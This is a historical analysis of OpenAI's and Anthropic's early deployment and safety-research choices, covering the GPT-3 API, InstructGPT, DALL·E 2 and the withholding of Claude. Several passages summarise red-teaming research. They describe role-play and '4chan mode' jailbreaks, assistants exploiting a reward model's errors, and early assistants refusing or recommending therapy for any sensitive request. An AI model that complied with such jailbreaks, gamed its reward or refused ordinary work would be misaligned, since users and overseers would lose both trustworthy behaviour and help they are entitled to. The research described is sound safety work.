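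By the same employee's account, the API began around January 2020 as a tool for OpenAI's own researchers, who had found that they learned more about their large models when more colleagues tried them. Soon people realised it might be good enough to sell. OpenAI also had an agreement with Microsoft, and so "a slight incentive to try and make some money". The account is anonymous, but Shevlane recorded it by 2021, before ChatGPT gave anyone a reason to revise it. It suggests that OpenAI valued learning from use before it had customers, although the users were its own staff and the lessons were about what the models could do.

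OpenAI opened its announcement on 11 June 2020 by inviting people to build products or help explore the technology's strengths and limits. It then said it would cut off harmful uses such as harassment and spam. Because it couldn't anticipate every consequence, it was starting with a private beta (a trial for selected users) and would share what it learned. It mentioned revenue only after this, as a way to help cover its costs.

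In the questions and answers below, the first question is why OpenAI decided to release a commercial product. OpenAI gave its need for funding first, and then its wish to see what problems arise in real use. It added that deploying powerful AI safely would be hard, and that it expected what it learned with its partners to help make future systems safe. This is recognisably the argument for releasing systems in order to learn from their use, though OpenAI stated it vaguely.

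The next question is why OpenAI chose an API over publishing the models, and it gives three reasons:

1. Selling access helps pay for research, safety and policy work.
2. The models are too large and expensive for most organisations to run, so an API makes them available to smaller ones.
3. An API makes it easier to respond to misuse. OpenAI can widen access over time, whereas it can't change access to a published model that turns out to have harmful applications.

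It is a little surprising that learning isn't on this list, because a developer can monitor what users ask for and what the model returns through an API, and so learn much more than it could from a published model. OpenAI instead presented the API as a means of control. Learning and control work well together, since a lab that discovers a problem after release can only act on it if it still controls access. But they are different reasons for offering an API, and a company could pursue either without the other.

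The order of the answers proves little about which reason mattered most, but Sam Altman, the chief executive, also emphasised money that day. OpenAI had created a for-profit arm in 2019 because, he said, big AI projects needed enormous amounts of computing. Altman told Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, that he didn't think OpenAI could succeed in its mission without doing things like this. He quoted Walt Disney on making money to make more films. He also mentioned learning how useful the technology was, which any company hopes to learn from its first customers.

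OpenAI gave both reasons, revenue and real-world learning, at launch. The surviving announcement is the version it updated that September, but VentureBeat reported both reasons on launch day. A blog also preserves a copy of the page as it stood by 31 July, with the same answers to the first two questions, word for word.

### Vetting, review and the end of the waitlist

OpenAI did change its answer about misuse between July and September. In July it was vetting users individually and expected to refine its rules as it gained experience. By 18 September it required a review of every application before it went live. Reviewers asked how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse.

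OpenAI now singled out applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt as especially easy to misuse. It suggested limiting the length of inputs and outputs, restricting topics, filtering the results or keeping a person involved. These suggestions are much more specific than the rules at launch, and seem to be based on three months of watching people use the product. But the update doesn't mention any incident that led to them, so some may have been precautions. OpenAI had also removed a sentence admitting that its models could cause harm in ways it hadn't thought of yet.

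Outside researchers found it harder to get access. OpenAI had set up an academic access programme, partly to study misuse, and had tens of thousands of applicants by September. It was starting with "a very limited number".

On 18 November 2021 OpenAI (2021) ended the GPT-3 waitlist for developers in supported countries, and said its progress with safeguards had made this possible. It cited application reviews, monitoring for misuse, a free content filter and newer models that followed instructions better. More than 300 applications were using GPT-3 by March 2021, according to VentureBeat.

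OpenAI widened access over 17 months, much as it had said it would in 2020. It continued to ban some uses because its safeguards were limited. For example, it prohibited adult content because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. A company interested only in revenue might have opened up sooner, although a shortage of computing power can also lead to a waitlist. OpenAI didn't publish a measure with the announcement of how much misuse it had found or how good the safeguards had to be before it could drop the waitlist. In March 2022, it published its main account of what it had learned about misuse.

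### The account OpenAI gave in 2024

In March 2024 OpenAI explained both releases again to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that was asking about models whose weights, or trained parameters, are widely available. OpenAI (2024) wrote that it had been unsure whether people could use GPT-2 maliciously and had "opted to experiment with" a staged release. It quoted the purpose it had stated at the time and said that seeing no significant misuse had given it the confidence to release the full model.

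The quotation is accurate, but it comes from the May 2019 update. In February OpenAI had announced only that it was withholding the model, and the retelling skips the three months in between. The line about confidence has a basis, since OpenAI had written in May that it hoped research on bias, detection and misuse would give it the confidence to publish larger models. But the comment leaves out the warning that OpenAI couldn't see every threat, as well as the other considerations from November, including the small gain in credibility and the wish to complete a test case.

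In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) went further and called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced. OpenAI's critics had already disputed that judgement in 2025. He added that the worry "led to us discovering the strategy of iterative deployment", which fits the dates better than the idea that OpenAI had the strategy from the start.

For GPT-3, the comment to the NTIA quotes two of the three reasons for choosing an API, funding and the ability to respond to misuse, but omits the one about smaller organisations. More surprisingly, it also omits the 2020 answer about seeing what challenges arise in real use, which was OpenAI's best evidence from the time for the learning rationale. OpenAI writes instead that the release "taught us and the community lessons" over several years. This passage describes those lessons as a result of the release, and OpenAI does not claim in it that it released GPT-3 in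 order to learn them.

In the comment, OpenAI also wrote that it and Microsoft had recently disrupted state-backed hackers who were using later models. It argued that this would have been impossible if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware. This example of the benefit of control fairly directly supports the reason about misuse that OpenAI gave in 2020.

OpenAI then described the benefits it had seen "across both product releases and weight releases" as benefits of iterative deployment. Neither the GPT-2 posts nor the API announcement had used that term. OpenAI explained why a lab needs to learn from real-world use by quoting its own 2023 statement.

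## 2022 before ChatGPT: OpenAI puts feedback-trained models into its product

Until 2021, OpenAI's research on human feedback was mostly separate from its releases of base models. The company combined the two in InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that it trained to follow instructions, and during 2022 it explained at some length what it was learning from customers. It published all of these explanations before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but several concern products that people had already been using for a year or more.

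OpenAI put an early InstructGPT model on its API in January 2021. On 27 January 2022 it made newer versions the default for API customers. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI called this the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product.

### How customers' requests became training data

OpenAI had trained the January 2021 model only to imitate answers written by contractors, without a reward model. Customers could try it in the Playground, a web page for typing requests to a model. OpenAI repeatedly notified them there that it might train on their data. Ouyang and colleagues collected these requests, stripped out personal information, dropped near-duplicates and kept no more than 200 from each customer.

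Contractors then wrote answers to some of the requests and ranked the model's answers to others. These two datasets also included prompts the contractors had made up, some based on what applicants for API access had said they wanted to do. The third dataset, about 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning stage, came entirely from customers. So OpenAI released a model, used people's requests to train a better one, and then gave that one to customers.

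The requests were quite unlike the material academic researchers used. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. Only about 18% involved classifying text or answering questions, tasks that are common in academic datasets because a computer can easily score them. The team also trained one copy of GPT-3 on each of two large academic collections of instructions, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the FLAN copy's 78% of the time and to the T0 copy's 79% of the time.

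The comparison favoured InstructGPT because the test questions, like much of its training data, were customers' requests. But OpenAI was selling the model to those customers, so it had good reason to care about that test.

### What the training improved

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, the base model, which had 175 billion. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 first received examples of how to follow instructions. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences.

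InstructGPT was also generally more truthful than GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the source text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often. The exception was the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a base model of the same size. People's preference for that small model, the paper's most striking result, therefore did not depend on its being more truthful on every measure.

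The results on toxicity and bias were weaker. When a prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. Without such a request, the two models were about equally toxic, and when researchers asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of bias.

Some of this happened because the team told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first during training, even if a request might be harmful, and left the problem of refusals for later. For the final evaluations it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". InstructGPT also sometimes accepted a question's false premise. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its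 altered state. The researchers suspected that the training data contained too few questions with false premises.

OpenAI also measured what it called an "alignment tax", the ability that a model loses when developers train it to do what people want. RLHF alone lowered scores on reading comprehension and translation from French, among other tests. Such losses matter for safety because customers may choose an unaligned model if the aligned one is worse at their tasks. Mixing ordinary text prediction into the training recovered most of the loss, though InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on two reading tests and on translation.

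### What OpenAI hoped to learn from a product

In January 2022 OpenAI justified the new default by saying that the models followed instructions better, made up facts less often and were slightly less toxic. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reported the same day that OpenAI had switched because InstructGPT was much less likely to go off the rails. Jan Leike, one of the project's leaders, told him that human reviewers and trial customers much preferred it, but also that someone could easily teach it to be more racist or sexist. OpenAI's reasons were the ordinary ones for replacing a product with a better one, and did not include learning from the model's release.

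The research paper gives the learning rationale. It came out in March, after the switch and more than a year after the first trial version. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that aligning existing models gave them "a clear empirical feedback loop of what works and what does not". Earlier alignment research had mostly been theoretical or had used small artificial problems and public datasets. They argued that working on a model with paying customers would show how effective their techniques were and where they fell short. They hoped to find methods that would also work on future systems, but conceded that this approach did not directly address problems that arise only with superhuman systems.

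The researchers concluded that alignment took relatively little computing, since training the largest InstructGPT model had required less than 2% as much as training GPT-3. They also found that the "alignment tax", the performance a model loses on other tasks when it is aligned, was low. And the model had learned to follow instructions in settings where contractors had given it very little guidance. When the researchers asked in French for a story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced more requests for stories, while InstructGPT wrote about the frog.

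A lab that had the customers' requests could have learned most of these lessons from its own tests. The researchers left out data from customers' finished applications, and contractors judged the answers without seeing what anyone wanted them for. Earlier in the project, contractors had also marked outputs as potentially harmful, but the team stopped this because it required too much speculation about how people would use the text. The claim to have tested alignment techniques in the real world is only partly right, because the paper's main measurements came from contractors, even though the requests came from real customers.

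Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the model was learning to satisfy the wishes of the contractors, the researchers and OpenAI's customers. They pointed out that a customer's interests may differ from those of the people who use its product. For example, a business might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible.

OpenAI trained the models it released to customers on the same human feedback as the models in the paper, but with a slightly different method that it had not yet described.

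### The lessons of March 2022

On 3 March 2022, nearly 21 months after it launched the API, OpenAI made the much broader claim that deployment had taught it "far more than would have been possible through research alone" about safety and misuse. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse*, where the claim appeared, supported it with lessons about misuse, measurement and the commercial value of safety work.

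The lesson about misuse has the best support. OpenAI had designed its early rules and detection systems for the misuse it expected based on its own and outside research, but it then caught and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Its pilot of long-form writing also led it to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content could be a greater risk than the long articles it had worried about.

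Here OpenAI corrected a research prediction through experience, as one would hope if deployment teaches something. But OpenAI did not break down the hundreds of cases by type or say how many users they came from, so outsiders can't tell how far wrong the original expectations were. It said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year. In *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), a joint statement with other developers, it urged companies to publish what they learned about safety and misuse.

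OpenAI said that existing tests often failed to reflect the risks it saw in practice. Some looked only at gender bias in occupations, while others lumped many harms together as "toxicity". Some used multiple-choice questions, although customers mostly asked models to write text. OpenAI built new measures of toxicity, as well as classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) to detect material such as hate speech and erotic content. It then used the classifiers to filter the training data for later models.

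This is probably the strongest example in the post, because OpenAI used something it had learned from running a product to change how it built the next model. OpenAI also admitted that when it first worked on GPT-3, it had filtered out toxic material less aggressively than it might have, because it thought of the model as an internal research artifact, not a production system. That fits what an OpenAI employee told Shevlane, that the API began as a tool for the company's own staff.

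OpenAI was less sure how to measure wider effects. It had seen GPT-3 make some copywriters and summarisers far more productive, and sometimes displace jobs, but it didn't understand the net effect, and its internal studies had often raised more questions than they answered. The same day, in *Economic impacts research at OpenAI* (2022), it asked outside researchers for help and said that measuring these impacts was essential to making smarter decisions about deployment. OpenAI was stating fairly clearly, in advance, something it wanted to learn from later use.

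The remaining lesson was that safety research can be good for business. Developers "overwhelmingly" preferred InstructGPT to the base models, and OpenAI expected that its work on getting models to answer more truthfully by looking up information could prove valuable too. But it did not think safety and profit would always coincide. More powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate and align, which would mean giving up immediate profit, and automated copywriting might please its buyers while making public information worse.

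The admission is to OpenAI's credit, but it makes the company's motives harder to judge, because safety and commercial interest are both reasons to release a safer model that customers prefer. The two would conflict in OpenAI's own example of a powerful model that needs more time before release.

The claim that release taught OpenAI far more than research alone could have seems right for misuse. The post offers very little evidence that it holds for the failure modes of RLHF, since its examples mostly concern what people did with models and how to measure the results.

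OpenAI had ended its waitlist only 15 weeks earlier, so most of the experience it described came from customers it had selected and whose applications it had reviewed. It said that it tried to learn as much as possible at small scale before larger launches. The evidence therefore supports a limited release much better than a general one. OpenAI also noted that other developers need not adopt its approach, and that some models benefit more than others from study before deployment.

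### The case for working on present models

On 24 August 2022, seven months after InstructGPT became the default, OpenAI set out its plan for aligning AGI in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022). Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu argued that researchers should try to align the most capable systems they have, learn which techniques work and where they fail, and improve them. They did not expect to find a solution that would work indefinitely. They wanted to build an AI good enough at alignment research, and aligned enough, to do most of the remaining work under human review.

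OpenAI said the API provided a "rich feedback loop" about how well alignment techniques worked on a very diverse set of tasks that customers would pay for. For example, some customers had found InstructGPT significantly less creative than the base models, a side effect of the training that OpenAI had not noticed from running public benchmarks. The discovery is modest and concerns quality more than danger, but the March post contains nothing quite like it.

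Other parts of the plan depended much less on customers. OpenAI expected people to find it harder to judge a model's work as models took on tasks such as finding every flaw in a large body of code. A model might then learn to tell its evaluators what they wanted to hear. OpenAI proposed training AI systems to help people evaluate models' work. In one experiment, a model criticized its own summaries, and people who read the criticisms found 50% more flaws. The researchers could run such an experiment with paid reviewers, and releasing a model to the public would have added little.

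OpenAI said plainly that it did not expect RLHF to be enough to align AGI. It described aligning the models on its API as much easier, since they weren't smarter than people and most of their tasks were easy to check. It also listed ways in which the whole approach could fail:

- It gave too little attention to robustness and to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.
- AI assistants might amplify small errors or biases when they helped people judge other systems.
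- The hardest part of alignment might have nothing to do with finding a good training signal.
- The least capable AI that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous to use.
- If AI changed abruptly, most of what researchers had learned from models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful.

The last of these matters most for iterative deployment. Learning from one model to make the next one safer works only if the two have similar problems. OpenAI expected the transition to AGI to be "somewhat continuous", but this was a forecast about technology that success with InstructGPT could not confirm. If a system behaved well while it was weak and badly once it was powerful, no one would learn much about the danger from its early releases.

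The list omits the possibility that the plan would speed up AI progress. Leike had raised this in a March 2022 post. *Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the post at length. He thought it plausible that a system built to help with alignment would be very close in design to one that accelerated AI progress more than alignment. Much of the daily work in alignment research is similar to that in other AI research, so by the time AI could contribute to alignment, it might already be automating the rest of the field.

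### The first use of "iterative deployment"

The phrase "iterative deployment" seems to have come from the release of DALL·E 2, a system that generates images from written descriptions. It doesn't appear in the March or August posts. In March OpenAI wrote that its approach to deployment "emphasizes continuous iteration", and in August it described its research as "iterative".

OpenAI was more cautious with DALL·E 2 than it had been with GPT-3. In the spring of 2022 it began with about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users, an approach it called "Phased Deployment Based on Learning", according to Analytics India Magazine. In 2021 Sandhini Agarwal, a policy researcher at OpenAI, had told a journalist that OpenAI had so far let scholars study GPT-3 for bias while companies were already using it, and that "maybe that should change for future models". Her remarks appear in an article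 preserved by the AI Incident Database, which presents the new approach as an improvement.

OpenAI then gave learning as a reason each time it let more people use DALL·E 2. On 18 May, Jang (2022) announced in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI would admit up to 1,000 people a week, and hoped to go faster as it learned more and gained confidence in its safety system. Users had created over 3 million images. OpenAI's systems had flagged less than 0.05% of downloaded or publicly shared images as possible violations of its rules, and reviewers had confirmed about 30% of those. In July, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* described a technique for making pictures of people, such as firefighters, more diverse. Early users had helped OpenAI develop and test it by flagging biased images. OpenAI wrote that wider access was part of deploying AI responsibly because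 it would teach the company more about real use.

On 20 July, OpenAI announced in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) that it would invite a million people from the waitlist and charge $15 for additional credits once they had used their free ones. The company said the preview had helped it make its filters more accurate and block attempts to create likenesses of public figures.

On 28 September, OpenAI opened DALL·E to anyone who signed up. It wrote in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) that scaling up the system while learning how people used and misused it "has required an iterative deployment approach". This is the earliest known use of the phrase in OpenAI's posts, nine weeks before ChatGPT, although a less prominent document may have used it sooner. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI removes waitlist for DALL-E 2, its powerful text-to-image AI generator* (2022) quoted the phrase that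 day as an "iterative approach to deployment", so either the reporter misquoted the post or OpenAI later edited it.

OpenAI applied the name after the rollout had been going on for about five months, but it had given the reason for the approach in May and July, while it was still deciding how quickly to admit people. DALL·E 2 is therefore better evidence for the learning rationale than the API, for which OpenAI gave its fullest explanation almost two years after launch. However, OpenAI never said what rate of violations would have made it stop, and by July it was also earning money from each expansion.

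OpenAI had recognised one drawback of this approach from the start. In its risk document for the DALL·E 2 preview, which the article in the AI Incident Database quotes, the company warned that even a harmless preview could show others what the technology could do and "motivate various actors to increase their investment". Keeping the number of users small does little to prevent that, because competitors can learn what is possible from a few published pictures.

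## 2021 to 2022: Anthropic studies feedback-trained models and holds Claude back

While OpenAI was selling access to GPT-3 and InstructGPT, former OpenAI staff at Anthropic spent about two years training and testing similar models without offering them to the public. They agreed with OpenAI that people learn about AI safety by working with large, real models, but they learned from paid contractors and one another instead of customers. This makes Anthropic a useful comparison for judging how much a lab's learning depends on having customers.

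### Leaving OpenAI

Seven people, led by Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, left OpenAI to found Anthropic at the beginning of 2021. On 28 May Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million. Dario Amodei said the company would make research advances and "then deploy these systems in a way that benefits people", but he expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term". Anthropic also planned to build human feedback more tightly into the development and deployment of large models. The announcement did not describe deployment as a way to learn about safety.

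The same day, Waters and Kruppa (2021) reported in the *Financial Times* article *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* that the split had followed disagreements about OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. The founders described the split more mildly in *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), a Future of Life Institute podcast from 4 March. Daniela Amodei said they had wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group who agreed with one another. Dario Amodei said they had already been making this bet, on scaling models up and making them safe, inside a larger organisation, but wanted one that made all its strategic decisions with the bet in mind.

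Later accounts are more pointed. Fortune (2023) reported that Amodei left because he wanted to build a more trusted model. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for *Time*, cited a person who had spoken to Amodei in 2020 and who said Amodei distrusted Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Amodei declined to comment on whether he had distrusted people at OpenAI. All of these accounts could be true, since founders have reasons to be polite about a former employer and, as competitors, to stress their differences from it. But the founders' own statements from 2021 and 2022 don't establish that they left because of how OpenAI released its models.

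On the podcast, Dario Amodei also explained why Anthropic was building large models. He found it plausible that advanced AI could threaten humanity, but thought the problem was hard to work on directly. He said existing models already had some of the worrying properties, so researchers could use them to study later problems early. The models were open-ended, unpredictable, and in narrow ways more capable than people. For example, they probably knew more about cricket than he did. OpenAI gave much the same reason for building large models, but its argument went on from building them to selling them.

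### An assistant for experiments

Anthropic had already published a version of this argument in December 2021, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Askell, Bai and colleagues set out to build a chatbot that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". They thought most alignment research was too specialised or too theoretical, and that anyone who could tackle the problem directly should do so unless they had a good reason not to. Until recently researchers had such a reason, because no general-purpose AI was available to study.

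Askell and colleagues wanted a general assistant because people can ask it for anything, so the many ways it fails show much more of what remains unsolved than a summariser's failures would. They worried that these problems might stay obscure unless researchers let people probe such systems "in any way whatsoever". The probing they described was by people they had recruited and instructed, although their reasoning sounds close to an argument for public release.

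If the researchers managed to align current models, they planned to study whether the methods still worked as models grew and to invite others to attack them. If they and others kept failing, they said, they could identify the hardest problems and would have a persuasive argument for more cautious norms about scaling up and deploying models.

In its first experiments, the team gave base models with up to 52 billion parameters a 4,600-word text before each conversation, made up of 14 invented exchanges with a well-behaved assistant. This alone improved large models' results on the team's tests of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, with little or no loss of ability elsewhere. Small models often got worse at other tasks, perhaps because the long text interfered with the task. The team also compared two ways for models to learn from people, by imitating good answers and by learning to rank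 answers. Ranking worked much better where quality was a matter of degree, as with summaries, but made little difference where an answer was simply right or wrong.

Anthropic's researchers wrote that people who deploy an AI must take responsibility for how they define alignment and how far they have achieved it. They also worried that developers might use progress on alignment as an excuse for carelessness.

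### Abilities that nobody has looked for

In February 2022, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) explained why a developer can't know everything its own model can do. Jack Clark, who co-wrote it at Anthropic, had earlier defended the staged release of GPT-2 as OpenAI's policy director.

A language model's average error in predicting text falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters, so they can forecast it before training. Specific abilities can appear much more suddenly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Both patterns can hold because any one task is a tiny part of all the text a model predicts.

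A model can also have an ability for some time before anybody tries to use it. A company had adapted GPT-3 for AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game. Players found that with the right inputs they could get the model to discuss anything, so the game in effect gave them general access to GPT-3.

For their own example, the researchers had language models predict whether an arrested person would offend again, though they thought nobody should use a language model for this. They used records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared their models with COMPAS, a risk-scoring program. Their largest model was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS. When the description included race, the model was 2.21 times as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants as for white ones. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92. Nobody had trained the models for this task, and both the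 ability and the bias grew with model size.

These findings could support releasing models, because a large public will try things that staff never think of, as the players of AI Dungeon did, or releasing them slowly, because a lab doesn't know what it is releasing. Ganguli and colleagues leaned towards caution. They recommended that developers invest in red teaming, which means having people attack a model on purpose, "so as to discover harms prior to deployment", and plan how to update the model afterwards. They also suggested giving academics the computing power to study large models and letting outsiders take part in decisions about release.

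But only one of their two examples came from a laboratory, where researchers found the reoffending result because they thought to look for it. Customers found the flaw in AI Dungeon after its release. Red teaming before release helps find both kinds of problem, but only those the attackers think to look for.

The paper also records what Anthropic thought about competition before it had a chatbot to release. Ganguli and colleagues listed money, science and prestige as motives for building and deploying large models. About a year after GPT-3 appeared, companies in countries including China, Israel and South Korea had announced models of similar size. The researchers expected many more developers to build such models and to have strong motives to deploy them despite the possible harm.

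### Weekly releases to contractors

Anthropic published its main work on RLHF, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), in April 2022. Contractors chatted with 52-billion-parameter models, which offered two replies at each turn. Some asked for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful reply. Others tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one.

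| Model that contractors talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Model that wrote several replies, usually 16, from which a reward model picked the best | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about weekly | 22,000 | none |

The team collected the last of these batches over about five weeks. A reward model trained mostly on mediocre replies is bad at distinguishing between good ones, so the researchers kept retraining theirs on comparisons of their latest assistant's replies. To check that this helped, they trained one assistant on the first batch of helpfulness data and another on an equal mixture of all three, with the same total number of comparisons. Contractors clearly preferred the second assistant. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the contractors' work had probably improved during the project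 too, which may explain some of the gain.

This process had the same structure as iterative deployment, but without customers, and the researchers used the word "deploy" for giving contractors a new model. When they needed more requests for the training itself, they had a language model write them. The model wrote 369,000 requests, compared with 137,000 from people's conversations, and both kinds were about equally efficient for training. OpenAI had used real customers' requests for this stage.

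When the team began selecting contractors, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the contractors' choices only about 63% of the time, well below the rate in OpenAI's summarising work. The contractors did little fact-checking and often preferred replies with web links that didn't work.

Helpfulness and harmlessness also conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Earlier in the project, many of the assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this to how they had collected the data. Because contractors attacking the model always picked the worse reply, the model learned what to avoid but was never shown a skilful response to a harmful request.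 Refusing was easy to learn and scored well. The researchers wanted the model to act more like a hostage negotiator, who stays in the conversation and tries to talk the person round. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests.

They also measured how RLHF goes wrong when developers push it too far. They split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained an assistant against only one of them. The two reward models agreed about its progress up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one it was training against gave it higher scores than the other did, so the assistant was increasingly exploiting that reward model's mistakes. Before this point the gains followed a surprisingly regular pattern:

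gain in score ∝ √D, where D is the average of ln(p_new / p_start)

D measures how far the assistant has drifted from its starting point, using the same ratio of probabilities as the drift penalty in InstructGPT's training. Doubling the gain in score takes about four times as much drift. If an assistant has gained one point by the time D reaches 20, it should have gained a second by the time D reaches around 80.

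The failure with the clearest implications for later models concerned honesty. As a test, researchers wrote two replies to a question about how American presidential elections work. One admitted not knowing, while the other gave a confident explanation that got the number of electors wrong. The reward model strongly preferred the confident one. Bai and colleagues concluded that human feedback will no longer penalise a model's errors properly once they become subtle enough. They found this without any public users, and it isn't obvious that users would have spotted such errors better than the contractors did.

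Models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters became less capable after RLHF, while larger ones matched or improved on their base models in most tests. Someone who studied only small models would have concluded that safety training makes AI worse. The result therefore supports Anthropic's case for working with models near the frontier, but it is not evidence for or against releasing them.

Bai and colleagues went further and argued against mixing safety research with commercial data. A company that trains on its users' conversations can cite their privacy as a reason not to share the data. They warned that AI as a whole could become less safe if alignment data becomes a competitive advantage. They wanted developers to publish alignment data and keep it separate from commercial data. This is a serious objection to the learning rationale, because the company that sells a product may keep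 the lessons from it to itself. Anthropic published its helpfulness data and later the attacks too.

### Nearly 39,000 attacks

Those attacks are the subject of Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, which appeared in September. 324 American contractors made 38,961 attempts to get a model to say something bad. They didn't know which model they were facing. There were three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and four kinds:

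- a base model with one example of a conversation
- the same model with the 14 conversations from the 2021 experiments
- a model that wrote 16 replies and showed the attacker only the two that a reward model rated least harmful
- a model trained with RLHF

How much RLHF helped depends on the measure. When the reward model scored the conversations, larger RLHF models were harder to attack than smaller ones, while the other kinds of model showed no such trend. But RLHF had trained those models to get high scores from the same reward model, so good scores were to be expected. The attackers' own ratings of their success, from 0 to 4, showed no clear trend with size for any kind of model. The evidence for the trend with size is therefore weaker than it looks, although the researchers did find that RLHF made replies less harmful on average.

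The 14 example conversations, which had looked effective in 2021, made no discernible difference against people deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Choosing among 16 replies gave the best protection, but the researchers thought this was largely because those models dodged the question. Raters also disagreed about what counted as a successful attack, scoring 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

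This large exercise still missed things. About 50 people made some 80% of the attacks. The models could write computer code, but the researchers saw no attempts to make them write malicious programs. The researchers also couldn't tell whether contractors who asked for bomb-making instructions were able to judge the answers. Anthropic's own staff, trying the RLHF model informally, found a kind of attack that wasn't in the data. The model complied when they asked it to play a malevolent character or to enter "4chan mode", named after a notoriously offensive web forum.

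The role-play attack supports both sides of the argument about release. A few employees found an important weakness without releasing anything, after 324 paid attackers had missed it. But a lab that finds new kinds of attack this casually probably has more left to find, and a general release brings in far more people. Anthropic also could not learn from contractors how often real users would try such attacks, or what they would do when nobody was paying them to misbehave.

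### Dating the decision about Claude

By then Anthropic had a chatbot it could have released. In March 2023, as it began offering Claude to customers, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version in the spring of 2022. Perrigo writes that training ended in the summer, some three months before ChatGPT's release, which would be around the end of August. He says Amodei then decided to continue internal safety tests instead of releasing Claude.

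Both dates could be right, since developers train a chatbot in stages and Anthropic may have had a first version in the spring and finished a better one by late summer. Anthropic itself gave the spring date, in the earlier of the two accounts, while Perrigo ties his date to the decision to hold Claude back. Either way, Anthropic had Claude at least three months before ChatGPT launched, and perhaps more than six. Anthropic's 2022 papers identify their models by size and training method, so it is unclear how closely those models resembled Claude.

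Anthropic's reasons for holding Claude back are harder to date. The podcast came out before or around the time Anthropic was training the first version, and it records a preference for research, not a decision about a particular chatbot. *Predictability and Surprise* records a worry about many companies rushing to deploy. Both fit Anthropic's later explanation well, but neither explains the decision. The earliest known public explanation is from March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT's release, so it is retrospective.

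In it, Anthropic said that it had put safety research first and tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It had begun to offer Claude because the best publicly available systems were no longer so far behind it. The passage doesn't mention a race, although the same essay warns that competition could lead companies to deploy untrustworthy systems. By 2024 Perrigo was reporting that Amodei had wanted to avoid triggering a race. NDTV reported that in February 2026 Amodei told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that the company had worried about starting "an arms race" and not having enough time to build the systems safely. The emphasis has shifted from research to racing, but the versions don't contradict each other, since a lab that avoids showing off a capability presumably does so because of how others would react.

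### Restraint, an unready product or a useful story

If Anthropic gave up a lot of money to avoid a race, that sacrifice would be hard to fake. Perrigo thought that holding Claude back had probably cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei called it "very commercially expensive" in the 2026 interview, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026). In 2024, he had told Perrigo that he suspected the decision was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

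The billions are a figure from hindsight. In the summer of 2022 nobody knew that a free chatbot would set off a frenzy of investment, so the sacrifice should be judged by what Anthropic expected to lose. The company had about 50 employees and was not short of money. It had raised another $580 million in its second funding round, which it said would pay for infrastructure to study the safety of large models. Amodei later told Fortune that when they started the company they had no idea how or when it would make money. A start-up with investors' money and no business plan gives up less by waiting than a company that needs the sales. Anthropic still gave up something, since being first with a chatbot that had left its own makers in awe was obviously worth a great deal.

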